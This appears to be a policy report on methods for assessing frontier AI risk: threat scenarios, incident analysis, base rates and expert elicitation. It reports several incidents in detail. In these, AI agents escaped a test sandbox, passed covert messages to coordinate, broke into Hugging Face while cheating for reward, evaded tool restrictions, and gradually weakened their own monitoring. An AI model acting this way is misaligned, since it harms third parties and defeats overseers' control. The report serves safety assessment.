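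Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the AI system. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and sort the sources of risk into capabilities, areas of knowledge and affordances (the tools, connections and surroundings that let a system act). A fourth category covers the parts of society and nature that could be harmed. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where a system does something dangerous well, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful.

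Here too, the number of combinations grows quickly, with twenty aspects forming 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The framework includes a matrix for pairs, but Wisakanto and colleagues advise against working through larger groups exhaustively and prefer to collect examples that people already know or can imagine. They accept a shallower analysis of each pathway for wider coverage. Even so, a thorough assessment requires substantial resources, and the tool that implements the framework was still in early user testing when they described it.

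Chin characterises whole risks by seven dimensions. Is the harm intentional? Does it come from competence or failure? Do humans, AI systems or both bring it about? Is one agent involved or several? Is the causal path linear, or does it contain feedback? Does the harm stay with those directly involved or spill over to others? Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? Six of these questions have two answers and one has three, so there are

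2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 possible profiles.

Chin applies the scheme to only six risks and does not try to fill all 192 places. The profiles are most useful for spotting neglected kinds of scenario, for example when an assessor's list contains only deliberate, linear harms by a single agent. They are less reliable as a classification, as Chin partly concedes by calling the choice of dimensions subjective. Chin rates gradual loss of control as "variable" on competence in the detailed discussion but as "competent" in the summary table. Chin also classes cyber offence as harm that stays with those directly involved, which does not fit well with an attack that hurts patients.

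SaferAI's division into actor, target and vector is the most practical of the three for misuse, because analysts can look for evidence on each part directly. It works much less well for risks without an attacker, for which Wisakanto and colleagues offer a better starting point. Chin's dimensions are useful for quickly checking a finished list.

### Merging, ranking and stopping

A provider that generates hundreds of combinations needs rules for reducing them. Two scenarios can reasonably share an entry if the same evidence would support or refute each of their steps and the harm falls on similar victims. SaferAI, for example, groups healthcare with banking because both hold a lot of data and attract thieves. That makes sense for the break-in, but the final harm is quite different, since a bank locked out of its systems mostly loses money, while a hospital may be unable to treat patients.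 The assessor could model the early steps once and the last step separately for each sector.

Ranking scenarios by what has happened before leaves out unprecedented ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their selection and give an example of a scenario it could miss, in which an AI agent uses an AI-driven worm to attack autonomous vehicles. They think the bias may be justified over the next twelve months because novel scenarios probably make up little of the total risk. That argument is reasonable for a short forecast but weak for a scenario that would be catastrophic if it occurred. Wisakanto and colleagues use likely severity to decide what to examine first, and report the highest risk they find in each group rather than the average. An assessor could rank scenarios separately by likelihood and severity, then model the top of each ranking.

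Analysts need rules for when to stop dividing a scenario into steps and when to stop adding scenarios to the list. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when an expert could estimate it. They also leave a step whole if there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. Dividing a step further makes each question easier, but it forces the analyst to pick particular routes, and an expert judging the larger step might have allowed for others. For the list, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors write down why they think they have sampled an aspect enough before moving on, rather than setting a fixed quota. A simple test for when to stop would be whether another pass through the categories, preferably by somebody new, produces only scenarios that merge with existing ones.

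A provider could also keep a list of rejected scenarios at very little cost. For criminals extorting a hospital operator, part of it might look like this:

| Scenario left out | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| A lone amateur attacks the operator | Unlikely to get beyond the first step | Trials in which novices complete the later steps with the model's help |
| An intelligence service attacks the operator | Little uplift, because the service can find flaws unaided | Signs that such services use the model to attack many more targets |
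| Criminals attack a chain of private clinics | Merged: same steps, evidence and kind of victim | A difference in the clinics' systems that changes a step |
| The model attacks the operator on its own initiative | Moved to loss of control | Not applicable |

The last column matters most, because a reason that was sound for one model may not hold for the next. It would also help officials judge whether a new model brings a "materially different" scenario.

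### An attack on a hospital operator

In the remaining scenario, criminal groups with some experience use a general-purpose model to extort a company that runs many hospitals. They gain access to its systems, spread through them, disrupt care and cause lasting harm to patients.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The model finds flaws in realistic software; groups with the model do better in trials than groups without it | The provider reliably detects such use; criminals can buy entry just as easily |
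| Spread | The model completes long operations in realistic test networks | The hospitals' systems are well separated; the model loses track in long tasks |
| Disruption | Past outages stopped operations or emergency care | Staff have practised working without computers; backups restore systems quickly |
| Lasting harm | Studies link earlier outages to deaths or worse recovery | Nearby hospitals take over urgent cases in time |

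The provider can test only part of this chain. Model evaluations help assess entry and spread, but disruption and lasting harm depend mainly on hospitals, which a software company knows little about. A provider that stops at its own test results has therefore not examined the steps in which people are hurt.

The evidence for the first two steps is also uneven. Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, as the most comprehensive sources. Both are expensive, and their results soon go out of date. The SaferAI team relied on benchmarks because they are cheap and easy to repeat. One of these, BountyBench, consists of 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or patch. It fits entry through a software flaw fairly well, but provides much less evidence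 about entry by deceiving an employee, for which Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark.

Writing out the steps also exposes a mistake in the chain, which treats disruption as necessary for the final step. Many extortionists steal data before they lock it and threaten to publish it. If the operator refuses to pay and the criminals release psychiatric records, patients suffer lasting harm even though every hospital has stayed open. The assessor therefore has to add a second route that bypasses disruption. Putting numbers on the steps is a separate task that depends on having the right routes.

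### Why loss of control is harder

Suppose an AI company lets a model write and change the company's code. Over several months, the model makes hundreds of small changes to the software that monitors it. Human reviewers approve each one. By the time somebody notices that the monitoring no longer catches certain actions, nobody can tell which changes to undo, and the model has become part of too many systems to switch off quickly.

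Few would dispute that the motive in the hospital scenario is money. Here the changes may come from a goal the model is hiding, a habit it picked up in training, or honest mistakes. These explanations need different evidence. Investigating a hidden goal requires propensity tests, which Carlucci and colleagues consider too immature to rely on, while investigating mistakes requires studying how well reviewers do their work. Barrett and colleagues report a similar division in the literature between active loss of control, where a system undermines its overseers, and passive loss of control, where people stop overseeing it.

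The sequence is also uncertain, because loss of control has no counterpart to ATT&CK. Chin acknowledges that the pathway for a sudden loss, in which a superintelligent AI builds drones and biological weapons, comes from a work of fiction. The pathway for a gradual loss starts with AI that is good at many jobs and ends with people who cannot support themselves. It has no obvious initiating event, which an event tree needs.

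Even the scenario's endpoint is open to dispute. The Code's definition of loss of control requires only that human control is no longer reliable. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as Barrett and colleagues quote it. The monitoring scenario might meet the first definition months before the second. Some researchers count the loss of control as a harm in itself, while others continue the chain until somebody is hurt.

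Researchers close to SaferAI disagree about whether a step-by-step method works for loss of control. Murray and colleagues intend theirs to cover all four of the Code's specified risks, though they note that loss of control has no ordinary baseline without AI. Carlucci and colleagues, who include Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, argue that such a method fails at every stage for loss of control, since there are no agreed steps, no catastrophic precedents and no dependable measures of propensity. Their case against a numerical estimate is convincing, but their case against writing down a sequence of steps is weaker, because a company can still test parts of the sequence, for example by planting harmful changes in its code and counting how many the reviewers catch. STPA can then show where control is weak, though not how likely a model is to exploit the weakness.

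### Scenarios that nobody imagined

A threat model covers only what its makers thought of. A fault tree can only be built for a harm that somebody has already named, and ATT&CK catalogues what past attackers did. A long taxonomy may even make this problem worse. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on its categories and overlook risks that fit none of them. Anthropic's lapse in biological filters is the kind of case the critics have in mind, since the route was simple in hindsight.

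Open-ended testing is a partial remedy, because testers who explore a model without a script may find behaviour that no scenario covers and can add it to the list. But finding nothing proves little. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that red-teaming can show what a model is able to do but cannot rule out other abilities, and that models may recognise a test and behave differently.

Outside contributors help because their blind spots differ from the team's. SaferAI refined its nine scenarios with four cybersecurity experts of complementary backgrounds. A nurse or a hospital manager might have added more to the last two steps of the hospital scenario than a fifth security specialist. However, reviewers are better at correcting what they are shown than at noticing what is missing. To check that its reviews worked, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who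 objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and does not show whether the expert would have noticed a missing step.

Assessors can also include a residual category for routes to harm they have missed. In a mathematical model this is the "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens by a route not shown in the diagram. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity, which amounts to assuming that the diagram is complete. Any other value looks arbitrary, but the rate of surprises provides modest evidence for choosing one. If a third of the worrying incidents and test results from the past year match none of a provider's scenarios, its residual category should be large. If nearly all of them match, it can be smaller. The same rate would be a reasonable starting point for setting the size of the Code's safety margins.

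## Learning from past incidents and near misses

Historical incident analysis can reveal routes to harm that nobody imagined. Assessors collect real cases, work out why each one happened and ask how it could have ended worse. Aviation accident investigators have worked this way for decades and can draw on a long record of broadly comparable flights. The record for frontier AI is short and the models change every few months, so assessors can learn a good deal about how things go wrong but much less about how often.

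### From a case to a scenario

An assessor first collects cases from databases, news reports, company disclosures and the provider's own logs. Measure 9.1 of the Code already commits signatories to reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases for serious incidents. The assessor then records each case in a common format that includes at least the date, the model, what the model had access to, the harm and the people affected. The common format makes it possible to compare cases and notice when two records describe the same event.

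Next, the assessor reconstructs the chain of events, including every point at which somebody noticed something or could have stepped in. The assessor should look for causes beyond the last thing that went wrong. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) deletes a company's files, the assessor also needs to know why it had permission to delete them and why nobody stopped it. For such cases, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) highlights records of the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. Developers have to keep these records before they know they will need them. According to the Code's recitals, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident.

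In downward counterfactual analysis, the assessor asks what small change would have made a past incident worse, whereas accident reviews usually ask how it could have been prevented. Catastrophe modellers in the insurance industry use this technique to learn more from a short record of disasters. For example, an assessor could build a scenario from Anthropic's lapse in its biological filters by supposing that one of the people with access was planning an attack. The assessor should change as little as possible and have a reason to think each change realistic. Almost any incident would end in disaster if the attacker got lucky four or five times, and the assessor would then learn little from the real case.

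### Public collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, records events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under a single number. The database held more than 1,300 incidents in 2026. Many involve deepfakes, chatbots or self-driving cars, and are weak evidence about risks that only the most capable models pose.

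The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news articles and covers thousands of events. It labels an event an "incident" if AI has led to actual harm and a "hazard" if harm is only plausible. The labels are not always reliable. In the monitor's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary describes breaches at two companies, but the explanation of the label states that no direct harm has occurred yet. Another entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), groups several articles about hidden instructions that can hijack an AI browser. The explanation for one article states that no harm had occurred, while the explanation for another states that attacks had already caused "unintended and potentially harmful actions". Incident counts from the monitor therefore depend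 partly on how journalists phrased their stories.

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. If national authorities adopted it, analysts could merge the authorities' records much more easily.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no new cases but uses a language model to sort incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and score how severe the harm was. An assessor can use it to check a list of scenarios for neglected kinds of harm. However, the tracker has the same gaps as the database, and its automatic classification can introduce further errors.

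These collections include only events that someone has made public, so they miss most of what happens inside AI companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers frontier models more closely. Its 24 incidents all come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share is more likely due to its publishing more detail than to its models misbehaving more often. METR also found too little public information on many incidents to grade them with confidence.

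### What signatories must report

Companies know about events that journalists never hear of, and Commitment 9 obliges signatories to tell the AI Office about the serious ones. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report after the provider becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
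| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

The ransomware attack on the forty hospitals would probably fall under the five-day deadline. The two-day deadline applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible, and most of the hospitals would presumably recover.

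The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to authorities. Signatories update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed, can wait for these later reports. So can any patterns from the provider's monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Both are especially useful for writing scenarios. The Commission has published a template for the reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

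A near miss alone does not require a company to report to the AI Office. It may still require the company to reassess its safety framework, because the Code lists near misses among the possible reasons for doing so, even if they involved another company's similar model. But a company can only respond to another company's near miss if it hears about it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that incident reports go to the authorities, not the public.

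The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers all the harms in the table except cybersecurity breaches, which only the Code mentions. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the other harms.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) allows a fairly detailed reconstruction:

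- **May:** During training, agents start leaving each other notes in a shared internal service. One reaches the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this activity late in the month.
- **4–8 July:** Heavy use by the agents brings the service down. Security staff rebuild it without realising that the agents have been using it to communicate, and testing resumes. By 8 July the agents have a new message board.
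- **10–12 July:** Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into dozens of its servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the breach.
- **19–21 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. It connects the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, then notifies the company and goes public the next day.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. It paused some training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold in late August.

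The incident happened partly because the models had learned to cheat for reward and rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so much of the break-in could not have improved their scores. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go.

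Other causes were organisational. OpenAI had software that monitored chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since by August the investigators knew what to look for. The people who handled the July outage also did not receive the evidence from late May in a form that made its importance clear. An assessor who recorded only "misaligned model" as the cause would leave both failures out of the next scenario.

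The account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, but it had outside advisers check its understanding, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), first published in Lawfare, listed what outsiders still needed to know in July: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what incentives the task created, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's account answered many of these questions five weeks later. Arnold and Llerena doubt that US state law required OpenAI to report anything. California, New York and Illinois define four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

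European law was clearer. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act, though future incidents may not be, and notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office. But the reporting deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models about nine days after it began. The unauthorised internet access on 26 May plausibly counts as a near miss under the Code's definition. If providers had been required to report near misses promptly, officials could have learned of it more than six weeks before agents found the Hugging Face login details.

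### How it could have been worse

| What limited the harm | Small change | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The victim was an AI company that detected the breach | The agents find login details for a hospital software supplier | Hospitals lose access to patient records |
| An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests | The alert comes two weeks later | The agents reach more companies |
| The agents were looking for answers to a test | The task rewards them for keeping hold of computing power | They conceal themselves and are harder to remove |
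| Some agents refused to join in, and some disrupted the transfer of private data | A different model produces fewer refusals | More private data gets out |

The change of victim is the least speculative. One agent came across a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform, while searching for answers, so chance already played a part in who was affected. The later alert is also realistic, given how long the earlier activity went on. The change of task is more speculative because OpenAI's account does not show how these agents would have behaved with a different incentive.

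An assessor who changes only the victim could write the following scenario. A provider tests agents on tasks that some of them cannot solve, and its monitoring does not cover the test. The agents share what they find, look for help outside the test and take over an account at a company that hosts patient records. Their activity overloads the company's systems, as agent activity overloaded OpenAI's internal service on 4 July, and several hospitals cannot access their records for days.

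This scenario involves loss of control without a superintelligent model or a hidden plan. Most of its early steps have already happened, which partly answers the complaint that loss of control has no agreed sequence of events to model. The last step, in which missing records lead to patient injuries, still needs evidence from hospitals.

### What company disclosures add

OpenAI disclosed this incident within days, but it had stayed quiet for weeks about another, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the two events followed a similar course. OpenAI said in a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had regarded the wiki case as an example of misalignment like others it had already shared, and that the AI community had no clear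 standard for reporting such behaviour.

OpenAI then began publishing incident reports regularly under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered another four cases, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

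Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude, the company's model, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. Cases this small would rarely make the news, but they are useful to assessors because they show how models respond to restrictions in ordinary work, which is a step in many loss of control scenarios.

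Companies still largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another case, the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it. In November, more than a year after the duty to report began, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

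### Base rates and zero events

A base rate is how often something happens relative to the number of opportunities. A count of published incidents is not a base rate because it leaves out how many agents ran, for how long, and with what access.

Anthropic has published some of the missing totals needed to calculate incident rates. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies to one model with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on, and is almost no guide to ordinary use.

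An incident rate can depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth case that the search had missed, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mostly because the larger scan included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

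For the worst harms, the count is zero. Suppose that events of some kind happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T.

One year without an event gives an upper bound of 3 events a year, and ten years give a bound of 3/10 a year, or about one event every three years. An analyst would need 300 years without an event to bring the bound down to one per century. The record can rule out only rates above these bounds, and the true rate may be far lower.

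The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any event. If only half of events are reported, ten years without a recorded event give a bound of 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6 a year. A recorded zero can easily be wrong. In July, Arnold and Llerena called the Hugging Face case the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. But in August, Anthropic discovered a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

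A constant rate is an even less realistic assumption, because models become more capable and more people give them access to important systems. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year and stands at r in the tenth year. The expected number of events over the decade is then

r × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 2r.

Setting 2r equal to 3 gives a bound of 1.5 incidents a year for the tenth year and 3 for the eleventh. Under this assumption, an analyst learns no more about the following year from ten years without an incident than from one such year when the rate is constant. Better safeguards could instead lower the rate, but a provider would have to show that they had done so.

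### Duplicates and uncertain causes

It can be hard to decide what counts as one incident. The July events affected Hugging Face, an application on Modal and OpenAI's own systems, and they led to several disclosures and many news stories. A database could reasonably record one incident or three. An automated monitor might also create a new entry when a later report adds details. Analysts can remove some duplicates by matching dates, models and victims, but only if the reports include this information.

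The cause of an incident is usually less certain than it was at Hugging Face, where OpenAI had the agents' records. After the attack on the forty hospitals, police might recover the ransomware without learning that a model had found the flaw. Even if they did learn this, they would not know whether the criminals could have carried out the attack without the model. Databases may therefore miss AI involvement in some crimes and overstate it in others, where a journalist or security company only assumed it.

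### The comparison with aviation

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator and removes identifying details from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, enough for analysts to spot a confusing runway sign or a badly worded procedure before it contributes to a crash.

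Signatories of the Code report incidents to the body that can fine them, which gives them a reason to decide that a borderline event falls below the reporting threshold. The Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than protection from penalties. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. This would encourage candour, but there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which company a report came from.

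Aviation also benefits from repetition, since thousands of similar aircraft fly the same routes under the same procedures, whereas a lesson about one AI model may not hold for its successor. Even in aviation, voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them. Reporting rules for AI are much newer than those for aviation. In July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

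### Harms without a precedent

No recorded AI incident comes close to the mass deaths that developers' safety frameworks describe. Assessors cannot estimate how often large incidents will happen by assuming a fixed ratio of small incidents to large ones, because the causes differ. For example, a thousand cases of models cheating on tests are little help in estimating how often somebody will use a model to build a biological weapon, because that depends on the attacker's intentions, materials and laboratory skills. Assessors have to rely on expert judgement for the steps in a scenario that have never happened.

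## Asking experts for probabilities

People often elicit expert judgement informally, by asking a colleague how likely something is and writing down the answer. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues argue in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that assessors should collect judgements as carefully as they collect data, in steps that others can repeat and criticise. This takes weeks, so it makes sense only where tests and records can't provide an answer. For example, nobody has data on how often criminals succeed in extorting a hospital operator with a model released last week.

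### Questions that experts can answer

A question that experts can usefully answer specifies the event, the period, the population of cases and the conditions. If they are asked "How likely is AI to help criminals attack hospitals?", one expert will picture a phishing email and another a national shutdown, so their probabilities will refer to different events. For the entry step, a more specific question could be: "Consider 100 attempts in 2027, by groups of about five experienced criminals, to break into companies that each run at least ten EU hospitals. The groups have full access to the model, and the companies' defences are the same as in 2026. In how many attempts does the group gain control of an administrator's account within 30 days?"

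If one expert answers 20 and another answers 60, they are now disagreeing about the same quantity. Experts give a count out of 100 because, according to Hemming and colleagues, people misread frequencies less often than probabilities. Hemming and colleagues also restrict elicitation to matters of fact. A ransomware specialist can estimate how many attacks succeed, but has no special authority on how many deaths society should accept.

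To estimate uplift, experts answer the same question again for groups without the model. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, describe the same method for clinical trials, where doctors estimate results with and without a treatment. They warn that people tend to anchor one answer on the other, so an analyst should not treat the two answers as independent.

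Murray and colleagues add a condition about what the model can do. They show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely a step in the attack would be to succeed if that task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. This means the model solves such tasks more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at harder ones. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team can then estimate the probability for a new model from its benchmark score without asking the experts again. However, the experts have to guess from a single task what else such a model could do.

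### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming and colleagues trace the protocol to requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Researchers later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. SaferAI uses it to collect expert estimates about AI-assisted hacking.

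First, each expert studies the questions alone and gives a private estimate. In SaferAI's version, experts also write down their reasons. A facilitator then shows the experts how their estimates compare and leads a discussion, mostly about the largest differences. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that only some of them knew about and to catch cases where they understood the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first, and an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula.

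For each quantity, experts answer four questions in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Starting with the extremes makes people consider the evidence for high and low values before they settle on a best estimate. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean they thought the truth was more likely to lie outside their range, which people seldom believe. For one-off events, such as a certain kind of epidemic in 2028, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question because the answer to the third is already a degree of belief, and few people can say how confident they are in that.

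Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best estimate for the entry step is 0.40, with a lower bound of 0.30, an upper bound of 0.55 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the analyst stretches each side by 80/60:

lower bound: 0.40 − 0.10 × 80/60 ≈ 0.27

upper bound: 0.40 + 0.15 × 80/60 = 0.60

This convention assumes that the width of a range grows in proportion to confidence, and it works badly near zero. If an expert gives a best estimate of 0.05 and a lower bound of 0.01 at 50% confidence, the lower bound at 80% confidence becomes 0.05 − 0.04 × 80/50 = −0.014, and the analyst has to cut it off at zero. Many steps in catastrophic scenarios have probabilities of 0.05 or lower.

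The protocol has decent evidence behind it in other fields. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it on questions about natural resources. It found that the group's pooled judgements almost always beat those of individual members, and that the discussion round improved the judgements further.

### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

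IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, a much older method in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own. Anonymity keeps prominent experts from dominating the group. Organisers have traditionally used Delphi to build consensus, though a group can also converge because its members get tired of being outliers. IDEA adds a live discussion and does not aim for consensus.

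Both methods normally give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, the experts give a range that they are usually asked to be 90% sure contains the answer. The analyst scores each expert on calibration and informativeness, then multiplies the two scores to get a weight. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give ten 90% ranges. Nine of Ana's contain the true value, as expected of a well-calibrated expert. Only four of Ben's do, so he is badly overconfident. All ten of Carla's do, but they are too wide to be useful. Ana would get the most weight and Carla much less. Ben might get none, since the model allows a cut-off for poor calibration.

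One argument for testing experts is that reputation is a poor guide to their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience hardly predicted accuracy. Hemming and colleagues report that earlier performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts. However, Cooke's model requires such questions. Analysts have applied it to Great Lakes fisheries and melting ice sheets, where scientists can draw test questions from long series of measurements.

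### Combining the answers

*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains that an analyst with several estimates can have the group agree on one figure or combine the estimates with a formula. The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of experts. For example, if three people put the probability of a harm at 1%, 5% and 40%, the mean is about 15% and the median is 5%.

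- The mean is (1 + 5 + 40)/3 ≈ 15.3%.
- The median, or middle value, is 5%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns the estimates into odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 40/60, and takes the cube root of their product, about 0.071. Turned back into a probability, this is 0.071/1.071 ≈ 6.6%.

If a provider had decided beforehand that 10% was too high, the model would fail under the mean but pass under the median and the geometric mean of odds. An extreme estimate also affects the three rules differently. If the highest estimate rose from 40% to 90%, the median would stay at 5%, the geometric mean of odds would rise to about 14% and the mean to 32%. If one person answered 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be zero whatever the others answered.

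The mean is easiest to defend if any of the three experts could be right and the analyst can't tell which, since one expert's 40% estimate of the chance of disaster should then count. It is a bad choice if that expert misread the question, which the discussion round is supposed to reveal. Murray and colleagues show experts the median during the discussion to limit the influence of outliers. Their final simulation draws on each expert equally often, which works more like a mean.

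No formula for combining experts' estimates is correct for every case, so a provider should at least choose one before it sees the answers, and report the individual estimates beside the combined figure. Jiang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering an elicitation plan in advance. An AI provider could register its questions and formula in the same way.

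### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise on AI, which covers whole categories of risk. It was a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. The researchers recruited through email, participant referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

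The experts rated 24 risks, each answering only for those they claimed to know about. They spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

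| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

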